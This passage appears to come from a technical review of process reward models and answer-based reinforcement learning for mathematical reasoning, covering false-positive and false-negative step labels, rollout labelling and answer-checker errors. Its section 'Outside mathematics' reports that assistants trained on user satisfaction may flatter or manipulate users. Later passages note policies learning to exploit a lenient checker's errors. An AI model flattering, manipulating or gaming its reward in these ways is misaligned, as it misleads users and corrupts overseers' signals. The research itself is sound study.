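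Coverage is a particular difficulty for written solutions. The situation at each step includes all the text so far, so by the tenth decision the ratio for a single step is also 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage are essentially the same for language models. The same ratio affects learning from step rewards, so the comparison with learning from final answers still holds, but it no longer follows that either method needs little data.

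Even with perfect coverage, the theorem concerns the total reward that a policy earns, not the merit of its individual steps. Adding 0.3 to the reward for the first step of every solution and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for the second leaves every total unchanged, so the change can't be detected from any number of totals. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, but it could make the step rewards useless for locating an error. Jia and colleagues note that errors of opposite sign can cancel in this way, and their proof needs only the sums to be accurate.

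The assumption about sums is also hard to reconcile with an answer check. Suppose the true reward is a quarter of a point for each sound line of the milk solution. The sound version should then receive 1 point, and the version with two cancelling errors should receive 0.5, but the answer check gives both 1. The data therefore don't contain the totals that the theorem requires. One can satisfy the assumption by defining the true reward as 0 for each of the first three lines and the result of the answer check for the last. The theorem then applies, but a learner that recovers this reward perfectly has learned nothing about whether the first three lines are sound.

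### Outside mathematics

Uesato and colleagues expected outcomes to be a better guide to the steps in mathematics than in most other domains, because a wrong step in a calculation usually harms the result. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the result. Their example is an assistant rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction. It may get higher ratings by manipulating users, and over repeated conversations it could steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

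In Wen and colleagues' notation, this is a domain where β > α, so the same algebra gives the opposite result. Suppose 90 percent of an assistant's replies are honest and please the user 60 percent of the time, while the rest are flattering and please the user 80 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.62, so honest replies get an average weight of about −0.04 and flattering ones +0.37. Outcome training would make flattery more common, and a step score derived from the same ratings would mark the flattering sentence as the helpful one.

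Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action separately avoids this incentive. If a person rates an action on its merits when the assistant takes it, a later change in the user's preferences can't raise that action's reward. Such a change could still happen, but training wouldn't favour it. The alternative is to keep the outcome measure and penalise any manipulation that people detect, which leaves undetected manipulation unpenalised.

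Judging actions directly requires someone who understands them. A developer can optimise the layout of a computer chip by measuring its area and power consumption, but rating each design decision takes an expert in chip design. When these arguments appeared, there was also little evidence about how well step supervision works outside mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which summarises the work of Lightman and colleagues, said it was unknown how broadly their results would carry over.

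## False positives: right answers reached by wrong steps

Even in mathematics, which is well suited to learning from final answers, a wrong step can lead to a right answer. This causes two kinds of error, both of which researchers call false positives. A *false-positive solution* reaches the right answer through wrong steps, as in the milk solution whose two slips cancel. The answer checker accepts it, so the policy earns the full reward. A *false-positive step label* marks an unsound step as good. This is an error in a reward model's training data, and it can occur even in a solution that ends in a wrong answer, as when "200 + 24 = 224" got a good hard label in the failed milk solution.

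### How lucky solutions become wrong labels

When a completer continues from an unsound step and reaches the right answer, the prefix and rollout together form a false-positive solution, which rollout labelling counts in the step's favour. The completer may have corrected the mistake or made a second mistake that cancelled it, or the answer may never have depended on the faulty step. The answer check doesn't distinguish between these cases. Outcome copying mislabels unsound steps more directly, because a single false-positive solution gives all of its steps a label of 1.

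Under the usual hard rule, a step gets a bad label only if every rollout fails. Suppose the completer recovers from a particular wrong step 20 percent of the time. Four independent rollouts all fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so the step gets a good label 59 percent of the time. With eight rollouts, it gets a good label 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent, of the time. The table gives the chance of a good label for other recovery rates.

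| Chance of recovering from the wrong step | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A stronger completer also makes these labels worse if it is better at repairing mistakes. Suppose one step in five in a dataset is unsound, and the completer recovers from unsound steps 20 percent of the time and nearly always succeeds from sound ones. With eight rollouts, 17 percent of the steps labeled good are unsound, hardly better than the 20 percent from labeling every step good. Nearly all the steps labeled bad are unsound, but they include only one in six of the unsound steps.

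A stricter rule would reject many sound steps on hard problems along with the wrong ones. If a step needs at least four successes in eight rollouts, the wrong step in the example gets a good label only 6 percent of the time, but so does a sound step on a hard problem from which the completer also succeeds 20 percent of the time. No threshold can separate the two steps, because their rollouts succeed equally often.

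Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried stricter thresholds for counting a step as correct while building PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models. With three million training examples and eight rollouts per step, raising the threshold made their PRMs worse both at choosing solutions and at finding errors on ProcessBench. They therefore recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds, the rule that lets through the most false-positive labels. In their data, rejecting sound steps apparently did more harm than accepting unsound ones.

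### How common false-positive solutions are

An answer checker can't detect false positives, so someone has to read the working to count them. The developers of Minerva, a 2022 family of language models trained on mathematical text, made an early estimate by checking the 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that about 8 percent of right answers on MATH came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning, ranging from under 5 percent at the easiest level to 30 percent at the hardest. These figures are rough because they rest on at most 20 solutions per level.

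Zhang and colleagues made a similar check of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a later model specialised in mathematics. They sampled eight solutions per problem from four problem sets, picked some with correct answers at random, and annotated them by hand. The share with faulty steps was substantial and grew with difficulty, from the school problems of GSM8K to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. ProcessBench draws on the same four sets. Zhang and colleagues found 7 false-positive solutions in its GSM8K part, 94 in MATH, 161 in OlympiadBench and 259 in Omni-MATH, and most of the PRMs they tested missed the majority of them. (The counts also depend on how many solutions the benchmark takes from each set.)

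Drawing more samples doesn't eliminate false positives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, generated up to 256 solutions per problem with Llama and Qwen models and used reward models to choose among them. They compared automatic accuracy, which counts right answers, with manual accuracy, which also requires a person to find the reasoning sound. Both generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them persisted, even when a PRM guided the search step by step. Annotators could overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so a stricter check would have found more false positives.

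The gap was wider for *pass@N*, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer, because each extra attempt is another chance to be right by luck. A policy that never solves a certain problem soundly, but reaches the right answer by luck once in a hundred attempts, has a 92 percent chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that pass@N overstates how much a policy could gain from a better method of choosing among its solutions. Lucky answers also affect a policy that trains on its own right answers, because its rare successes on the hardest problems are the most likely to come from wrong steps.

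In their examples, models reach right answers with missing or incorrect calculations. On a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with integer answers from 0 to 999, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct outlined a seven-step plan, calculated nothing, and gave the correct answer, 245. On another problem, a Qwen model needed the whole-number part of a quantity. It calculated 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still correctly answered 3. The general-purpose Llama models had higher false-positive rates on AIME problems than the mathematical Qwen models, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this mainly to Llama's more frequent leaps in reasoning and logical errors.

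Estimates for reasoning models vary widely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 percent of the time. The figure was 14.3 percent for o3-mini and zero for o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0.

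On a set of final-answer competition problems, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that only 59.5 percent of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about as many answers right as o3, but according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8 points and o3's by nearly 30.

Newer models still score higher on final answers than on complete solutions to research-level problems. *IMProofBench* (2025) estimates that GPT-5.4 gives a complete solution in 49 percent of cases and scores 75 percent on questions with a final answer. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so the difference isn't a false-positive rate. On the 40 problems with both kinds of score, the correlation was 0.51.

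### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated how faulty reasoning leads to right answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH, AIME, OlympiadBench and the American Mathematics Competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and refined the list to six types.

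| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a true rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after several confused lines, without deriving it | 21 |
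| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases. These solutions often rely on a true claim without justifying it, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on how much justification the annotators require.

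Miracle steps are harder to explain. One problem asks for all pairs of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers such that, for every *n*,

f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n) + g(n+1) = f(n+1) + 1,

where f^k(n) means applying *f* to *n* a total of *k* times. The answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model first tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both failed at n = 1. It then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, which is the miracle step. It tested the pair only at n = 1 and accepted it for all *n*.

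To show that no other pair works, the model assumed g(n) = 1 and treated f²(n), which means *f* applied twice, as *n* squared. This gave n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for every *n* above 1. If that calculation were right, it would rule out the pair the model had just accepted. The model still concluded that this pair was the only solution, and an answer checker would give the response full marks.

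Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach answers without reasoning by making it output only a final answer and collecting 64 leading candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other types of false positive. Choosing 64 of the thousand possible AIME answers at random would include the correct one only 6.4 percent of the time, so the model has some way of finding answers that doesn't depend on the written steps.

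Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised many of the answers during pretraining and falls back on them when a derivation fails. They consider simple guessing unlikely, because the candidates differed from problem to problem and the method worked about as well on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions. But a model that could narrow down the answer from the wording of an unfamiliar problem would also do well on this test. There were also few miracle steps to study, and they acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. Problems written after the model's training would be a better test, because the model couldn't have memorised their answers.

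Stronger models made similar mistakes on a deliberately difficult set of 32 problems, on which the small model had found the right answer at least once but never by sound reasoning. Human annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, since it often left out steps that the annotators needed to see. These figures don't estimate how often the models produce false positives in general, because of how the researchers chose the problems.

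### Replacing the answer check with a rubric

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues built a *rubric reward model*, which grades a whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ten-point schemes, with criteria aimed at the six failure types. A scheme might require the solver to check the conditions for an operation or explain how one result leads to the next, but it had to accept any valid method. Gemini then graded sample solutions using these schemes, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the grades. In reinforcement learning, that model's score replaced the answer check as the reward.

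The rubric model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An existing PRM scored 0.38, and a model prompted with the list of failure types scored 0.55. The next table compares policies trained with the two rewards. "Verified" means Gemini also accepted the reasoning.

| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
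| AIME 2024 problems with a verified solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps, counted by Gemini | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions, counted by Gemini | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions, counted by Gemini | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance, counted by Gemini | 67 | 118 |
| Right-answer solutions that people judged unsound | 152 of 403 (38%) | 153 of 457 (33%) |

Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, while irrelevant errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which give more chances for small mistakes. In one problem, a point is reflected in the horizontal axis, moved up two units and reflected in the vertical axis. After six rounds it is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The answer-trained policy treated each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return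 any point to its starting place, so the policy got the right answer by luck. The rubric-trained policy noticed this pattern and used it correctly, but its solution is also a false positive because it miscalculated one point while checking its work.

The human judgements in the last row show a smaller improvement than Gemini's counts. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but a third of the rubric-trained policy's right answers still had faulty reasoning. The other rows are less independent than the human judgements because Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training examples and judged most of the results. Its counts of error types also leave out solutions that it gave full marks under the rubric, so they miss the false positives that the rubric can't penalise.

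Gemini was a strict judge, flagging 388 solutions of which the annotators considered 93 sound. It accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions they considered unsound, or 3 percent. Even this small error rate matters when one accepted solution in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. If a policy wrote 100 flawed solutions with the right answer, and Gemini had an independent 3 percent chance of accepting each, it would accept at least one 95 percent of the time. The verified AIME scores are therefore probably too high for both policies.

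A policy can still earn the maximum rubric reward with unsound work, since 17.6 percent of the solutions that the rubric model scored ten out of ten were false positives. The method also depends on a model that can already solve the training problems, because the researchers discarded problems on which Gemini disagreed with the reference answer. The rubric model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so it may undervalue valid methods that the policy discovers later. The researchers did not test Gemini as a direct grader without rubrics because they considered it too expensive, so some of the benefit may come from having Gemini as a teacher and not from the rubrics.

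### Are false positives too rare to matter?

Some recent evidence suggests that strong models seldom get right answers from bad arguments. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error. In 8 of these, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. Another 7 errors were in side remarks, and 7 were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't change the answer. Only 2 of the 154 solutions had a serious fault in the main argument. In one of them, the model wrongly treated two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, as identical, but the answer was still right because the problem asked only how many values were below 14.

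That is a rate of about 1 percent for serious faults and 16 percent for errors of any kind. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because the model hadn't proved it, so many of the failures Mang and colleagues listed wouldn't have counted. Their labels are also uncertain, because the physicists and the language models that independently checked the solutions agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

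Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, gave models 382 competition problems and accepted a solution only if it had the right answer and a judge model found the argument complete. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93.4 percent of the time. Even if every rejected solution had the right answer, at most 6.6 percent of the model's right answers could have been false positives by the judge's standard. But the judge was only 93.5 percent accurate in a check of 200 solutions, so its mistakes could be as common as the false positives.

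The human labels from the miracle-steps study show a much higher rate for weaker policies on hard problems. These figures combine the answer-trained and rubric-trained policies:

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions checked | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 (14%) |
| AIME | 71 | 29 (41%) |
| AMC | 236 | 107 (45%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) |

The low and high rates are compatible, because difficulty is relative to the policy. As before, let *p* be the share of solutions that are sound, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The share of right answers that are false positives is

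(1 − *p*)β / [*p*α + (1 − *p*)β].

With α = 0.95 and β = 0.05, this gives:

| Share of solutions that are sound | Share of right answers that are false positives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 2% | 72% |

In every row, unsound reasoning reaches the right answer one time in twenty. False positives make up a larger share of right answers only because sound solutions become rarer. A strong model can therefore have very few false positives among its right answers on problems where a small model has many, but it can also have many on problems near the limit of its own ability.

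Reinforcement learning gives extra weight to the harder cases. Under GRPO with an answer-only reward, a group of solutions that all have the right answer produces no update, because each reward equals the group's mean. The policy therefore learns nothing from the easiest problems and learns instead from those it gets right only some of the time.

Step labels can be wrong even when false-positive solutions are rare. Suppose 90 percent of solutions are sound and reach the right answer, and the other 10 percent contain a wrong step from which the policy recovers 20 percent of the time. Only about 2 percent of right answers are then false positives. But if the completer recovers equally often, hard labels from eight rollouts still mark 83 percent of the wrong steps as good, because the labelling error depends on how often the completer recovers, not how often the policy makes mistakes. Most of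 the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found had been repaired by the model or didn't affect the answer. Such errors may do little harm to a solution, but they are the easiest for a completer to recover from, so rollout labels are especially likely to miss them.

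## False negatives: sound steps marked as wrong

A *false-negative step label* marks a sound step as wrong. The correct second line of the milk problem, "68 + 82 + 50 = 200", could get such a label for three reasons. The completer may be too weak to finish the problem from there. It may finish correctly but write the answer as "616 dollars", which a strict answer checker rejects because the reference answer is "616". Or the developer may use outcome copying on a solution that contains this line and goes wrong only in the final multiplication.

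### Completers that can't finish

Under the usual hard rule, a sound step is marked wrong if every rollout from it fails. If each rollout has a 10 percent chance of success, eight independent rollouts all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

| Chance of success per rollout | All 4 fail | All 8 fail | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

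The risk of a false negative accumulates over the steps of a solution. Suppose that a completer's chance of success after each of the first four steps of a sound solution is 10, 15, 30 and 60 percent, respectively. With eight rollouts per step, at least one of these steps gets a bad label 61 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first bad one from their training data because they considered steps after an error irrelevant, so one false negative near the start also removes the sound steps that follow it.

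*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench to find where these errors occur, using four completers and eight rollouts per step. It also measured the completer's "self-confidence" on each problem, which is the share of 16 fresh attempts from the bare problem that reach the right answer, not how sure the model is. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completer seldom solved. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late were most common on problems it usually solved, because it could repair mistakes. For the Llama completer, these late labels were spread more evenly.

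Using a larger completer doesn't necessarily help. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The rollout labels matched the human labels 61 to 67 percent of the time across seven completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest completer reached only 63 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20 percent.

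PRMs trained on rollout labels can learn to reject sound work. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of labels and tested each version on ProcessBench. The table shows the percentage of sound solutions each version accepted and the percentage of flawed solutions in which it found the first error.

| Training labels | GSM8K: sound accepted | GSM8K: errors found | OlympiadBench: sound accepted | OlympiadBench: errors found |
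|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 95.3 | 53.1 | 87.3 | 35.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts | 90.2 | 67.1 | 28.0 | 13.2 |
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 95.9 | 46.4 | 93.8 | 7.4 |

The model trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts did well on school problems but rejected nearly three quarters of the sound olympiad solutions. The Math-Shepherd version accepted almost everything and missed the errors. Wu and colleagues' PRM learned from the same Math-Shepherd labels, which suggests that its very low Omni-MATH score came mostly from missing errors, not from rejecting sound openings. Rollout labels can evidently make a model either too strict or too lenient. Zhang and colleagues' model may have been stricter because their roughly 500,000 problems included more that their completers seldom solved, but they didn't test this explanation.

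### More rollouts, lower thresholds

A developer can reduce false negatives by sampling more rollouts or by requiring fewer successes, but both changes also cause more unsound steps to be marked as right. The next table compares a sound step from which the completer succeeds 30 percent of the time with an unsound step from which it succeeds 5 percent of the time.

| Rule for a good label | Sound step marked bad | Unsound step marked good |
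|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 16 | 0.3% | 56% |
| At least 1 success in 8 | 6% | 34% |
| At least 2 successes in 8 | 26% | 6% |
| At least 4 successes in 8 | 81% | under 0.1% |

The better threshold, one success in eight or two, depends partly on how many steps are sound. If four steps in five are sound, requiring one success mislabels about 11 percent of all steps, while requiring two mislabels about 22 percent. The stricter rule catches many more unsound steps, but it also rejects many sound ones, and because sound steps are more numerous here, the total error doubles. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues' PRMs did best when a single success was enough to label a step good, and got worse as the threshold rose from 1/8 to 7/8.

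Soft labels use the success rate itself as the target, so they need no threshold, but a sound step with a 10 percent success rate still gets a target of only about 0.1. In Zhang and colleagues' first trial, hard labels gave 65.5 percent accuracy in best-of-8 selection and soft labels 64.4 percent, both below the 66.2 percent for majority voting. On ProcessBench, both scored 40.2. A later comparison on three million examples also found little difference. Zhang and colleagues suspected that noise had obscured any difference between the two kinds of label, because hard labels did clearly better after the researchers filtered the data with a language-model judge.

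A low threshold can label unsound steps as good, even when it is the best threshold available. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 565,000 solutions to problems with images, in which a step was labelled good if at least one of 16 rollouts succeeded. They trained PRMs on two subsets, each a quarter of the data. One contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and the other favoured solutions with both good and bad steps. About 11 to 13 percent of the steps in each subset were labelled bad, but the mixed subset, whose steps had a higher average success rate (0.72 against 0.60), gave better results. Li and colleagues concluded that steps labelled good after only a few successes often behave like mislabelled ones. Some of those steps may have been sound, however, because hard problems can also lead to low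 success rates.

The threshold can also vary with the problem. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from the problem alone, and mark the step as good if the ratio is above 0.5. A step that lowers the rate from 10 to 8 percent has a ratio of 0.8 and passes. A mistake that cuts it from 90 to 30 percent has a ratio of 0.33 and fails, although the usual hard rule would almost certainly have accepted it. To make the ratio reliable on hard problems, they start with 16 rollouts from the problem alone and add more until over ten succeed.

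The researchers used this method, called EpicPRM, to build a training set of only 50,000 labelled steps. A PRM trained on this set chose among 128 solutions that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy generated for each MATH500 problem. It picked the right answer 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd and 35.8 percent for one trained on PRM800K. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show how many sound steps the new threshold saved from being marked wrong. When the researchers compared their ratios with human labels, some correct steps still had low ratios, which they attributed to unconventional reasoning that led the completer into errors.

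### Sound steps before a late slip

Outcome copying needs no completer, but it marks every sound step in a failed solution as bad. The later the first error comes, the more sound steps it mislabels. In Sun and colleagues' data on 22,000 failed solutions, the first error tended to come later on easier problems. This would be consistent with easy problems failing mostly through slips in calculation and hard ones through a wrong approach.

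When solutions share the same opening lines, labels from the successful ones can offset the incorrect labels that failed ones give to sound steps. Hard problems have fewer successful solutions than easy ones, so less of this correction happens. If only 5 percent of solutions with a certain sound opening succeed, the ideal prediction after that opening is 0.05, and more training on the same kind of data won't raise it.

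Zhang and colleagues' tests included two reward models that learned from labels on whole solutions. EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit PRM, accepted 42.0 percent of the sound GSM8K solutions and 19.8 percent of the sound OlympiadBench ones. They also applied Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model that normally scores finished solutions, to one prefix at a time, and it accepted 46.1 and 56.6 percent. Neither model is a pure case of outcome copying, but both rejected more than half of the sound solutions even to GSM8K's grade-school problems, where the PRM trained on human labels rejected fewer than one in twenty.

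### Answer checkers that reject right answers

Rule-based checkers, which compare answers using hand-written rules, rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. People agreed with those verdicts almost perfectly on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14 percent of right answers on average, and 22 percent on the hardest set. A rule-based checker may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. The checkers rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

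Many rejections have more trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures in one widely used configuration, which could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added. Policies don't produce these variants equally often, so the figures show where the checkers are weak, not how often they err in training.

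In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 model-written answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language-model judges rated 38.5 percent of them as right, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake by the judges. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, not of all right answers, so it isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14 percent.

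Sometimes the fault is in the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these answers, 16.4 percent were right, because the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. Ding and colleagues found that adding some collections of synthetic problems made their PRM markedly worse, and suspected that unsolvable problems and wrong reference answers were the cause.

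The effect of the checker's mistakes on step labels depends on whether they are independent. For the sound step with a 10 percent chance of success per rollout, a checker that rejects 14 percent of right answers at random raises the chance that all eight rollouts appear to fail only from 43 to 49 percent. But if the reference answer is wrong, or the checker can't parse the only natural form of the answer, it rejects every correct rollout. Every sound step in every solution to that problem then gets a bad label, and more rollouts won't change that. The survey reports a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight solutions to the same problem, although the problem's shared difficulty may explain part of it.

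### What rejected answers cost in training

Rejecting correct answers also affects the policy directly. Suppose two of eight solutions to a problem are correct. If the checker rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and GRPO makes no update. If it rejects only one, the accepted solution gets a weight of +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

Gupta and Joshi give a formula for random errors. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

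J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 0.14, J is 0.86, so the learning signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. The survey finds that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors that depend on the form of the answer can lead the policy to learn odd behaviors. In one experiment described in the survey, a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

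Xu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult problems and found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20 percent of the solutions on average. Early in training, it marked all eight attempts as wrong for 50 percent of the problems, but all eight were actually wrong for only 35 percent. The policy therefore learned nothing from many problems it had begun to solve.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model meant to catch these errors by rechecking each rejected answer. It added 6 percent to the training time and raised average accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent for one policy and from 57.2 to 60.0 percent for another. But training used problems chosen because the checker had made mistakes on them, and one of the four test sets consisted of problems whose answers are hard to check. Without that set, the average gains were about 0.2 and 1.6 points.

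Huang and colleagues found a similar result on a more ordinary training set. Adding a small language model as a second checker raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and increased training time by 25.7 percent. A version they fine-tuned for checking was more accurate on fixed test answers, but the policy learned to exploit its errors and reached a best score of only 55.6 percent. A more lenient checker recovers right answers but can reintroduce false positives, which a policy can learn to trigger.

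### Cleaning the labels

Ding and colleagues' SCAN method is designed to clean rollout labels without a stronger judge. In its basic form, a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems and later acts as the completer. For problems the model usually solves, SCAN adds solutions with right answers to the training set with every step marked good. When a solution to one of these problems has a wrong answer, the model runs eight rollouts from each step, stopping at the first step from which all eight fail. SCAN leaves out wrong solutions to problems the model seldom solves, because rollouts most often mark sound steps as wrong on those problems.

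The method also softens the labels just before the apparent error, since completers tend to place it a little late. The two steps before it get the label

min(success rate after the step / success rate from the bare problem, 1),

and earlier steps keep a label of 1. Suppose that the model solves a problem 60 percent of the time and all rollouts fail from step 5. If three of eight rollouts succeed from step 4, its label is 0.375/0.6, or about 0.63. Dividing by the success rate from the bare problem keeps a weak completer from giving systematically lower labels than a strong one.

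Using ProcessBench as a substitute for their own unlabelled data, Ding and colleagues estimated that SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2 to 19.1 percent with a Llama completer and from 51.8 to 29.4 percent with a Qwen one. Some of this improvement comes from leaving out difficult problems rather than labelling them better. A PRM trained on 197,000 examples from three completers scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

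That is a strong result for labels made without human grading, but the new PRM still accepted only 47.8 percent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and 53.1 percent of those from Omni-MATH. The human-trained PRM accepted more than 86 percent of both. SCAN's higher average came from finding more errors. In a small test by type of error, it caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that its rule for right-answer solutions also accepts any false positives among them.

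Xie and colleagues' noise-aware method has two stages. In the first, a language-model judge reads the successful rollouts and discounts those that explicitly correct the step in question. This reduces false positives and uses evidence beyond the final answer. The second stage, which is meant to reduce false negatives, uses only the PRM and its existing labels. After training, the PRM scores every step again, and its score replaces the current label if the two differ by more than a threshold δ. For example, a sound step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.8 gets a new label of 0.8. A new PRM then trains on the revised labels. The process runs three times, with δ set to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn.

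The same rule would change a correct label of 0 if the PRM wrongly scored the step at 0.8. It helps only if the model is usually right when it disagrees with its labels. Xie and colleagues argue that it is, because little noise remains after the first stage. But in their own check, labels made with the same completer and judge still matched human labels only 69 percent of the time.

| PRM | ProcessBench average | OlympiadBench: sound accepted | OlympiadBench: errors found |
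|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout labels | 30.4 | 60.1 | 12.6 |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 61.2 | 22.5 |
| After relabelling | 57.4 | 60.5 | 35.8 |

The average nearly doubled, but the model accepted almost the same share of sound olympiad solutions as before. Relabelling may still have removed some false negatives inside flawed solutions. On ProcessBench, a model must locate the first error exactly, so marking an earlier sound step as wrong counts as a failure. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a line correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, apart from a mistyped digit. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this line 40.3 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 89.1.

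### Perfect estimates of success

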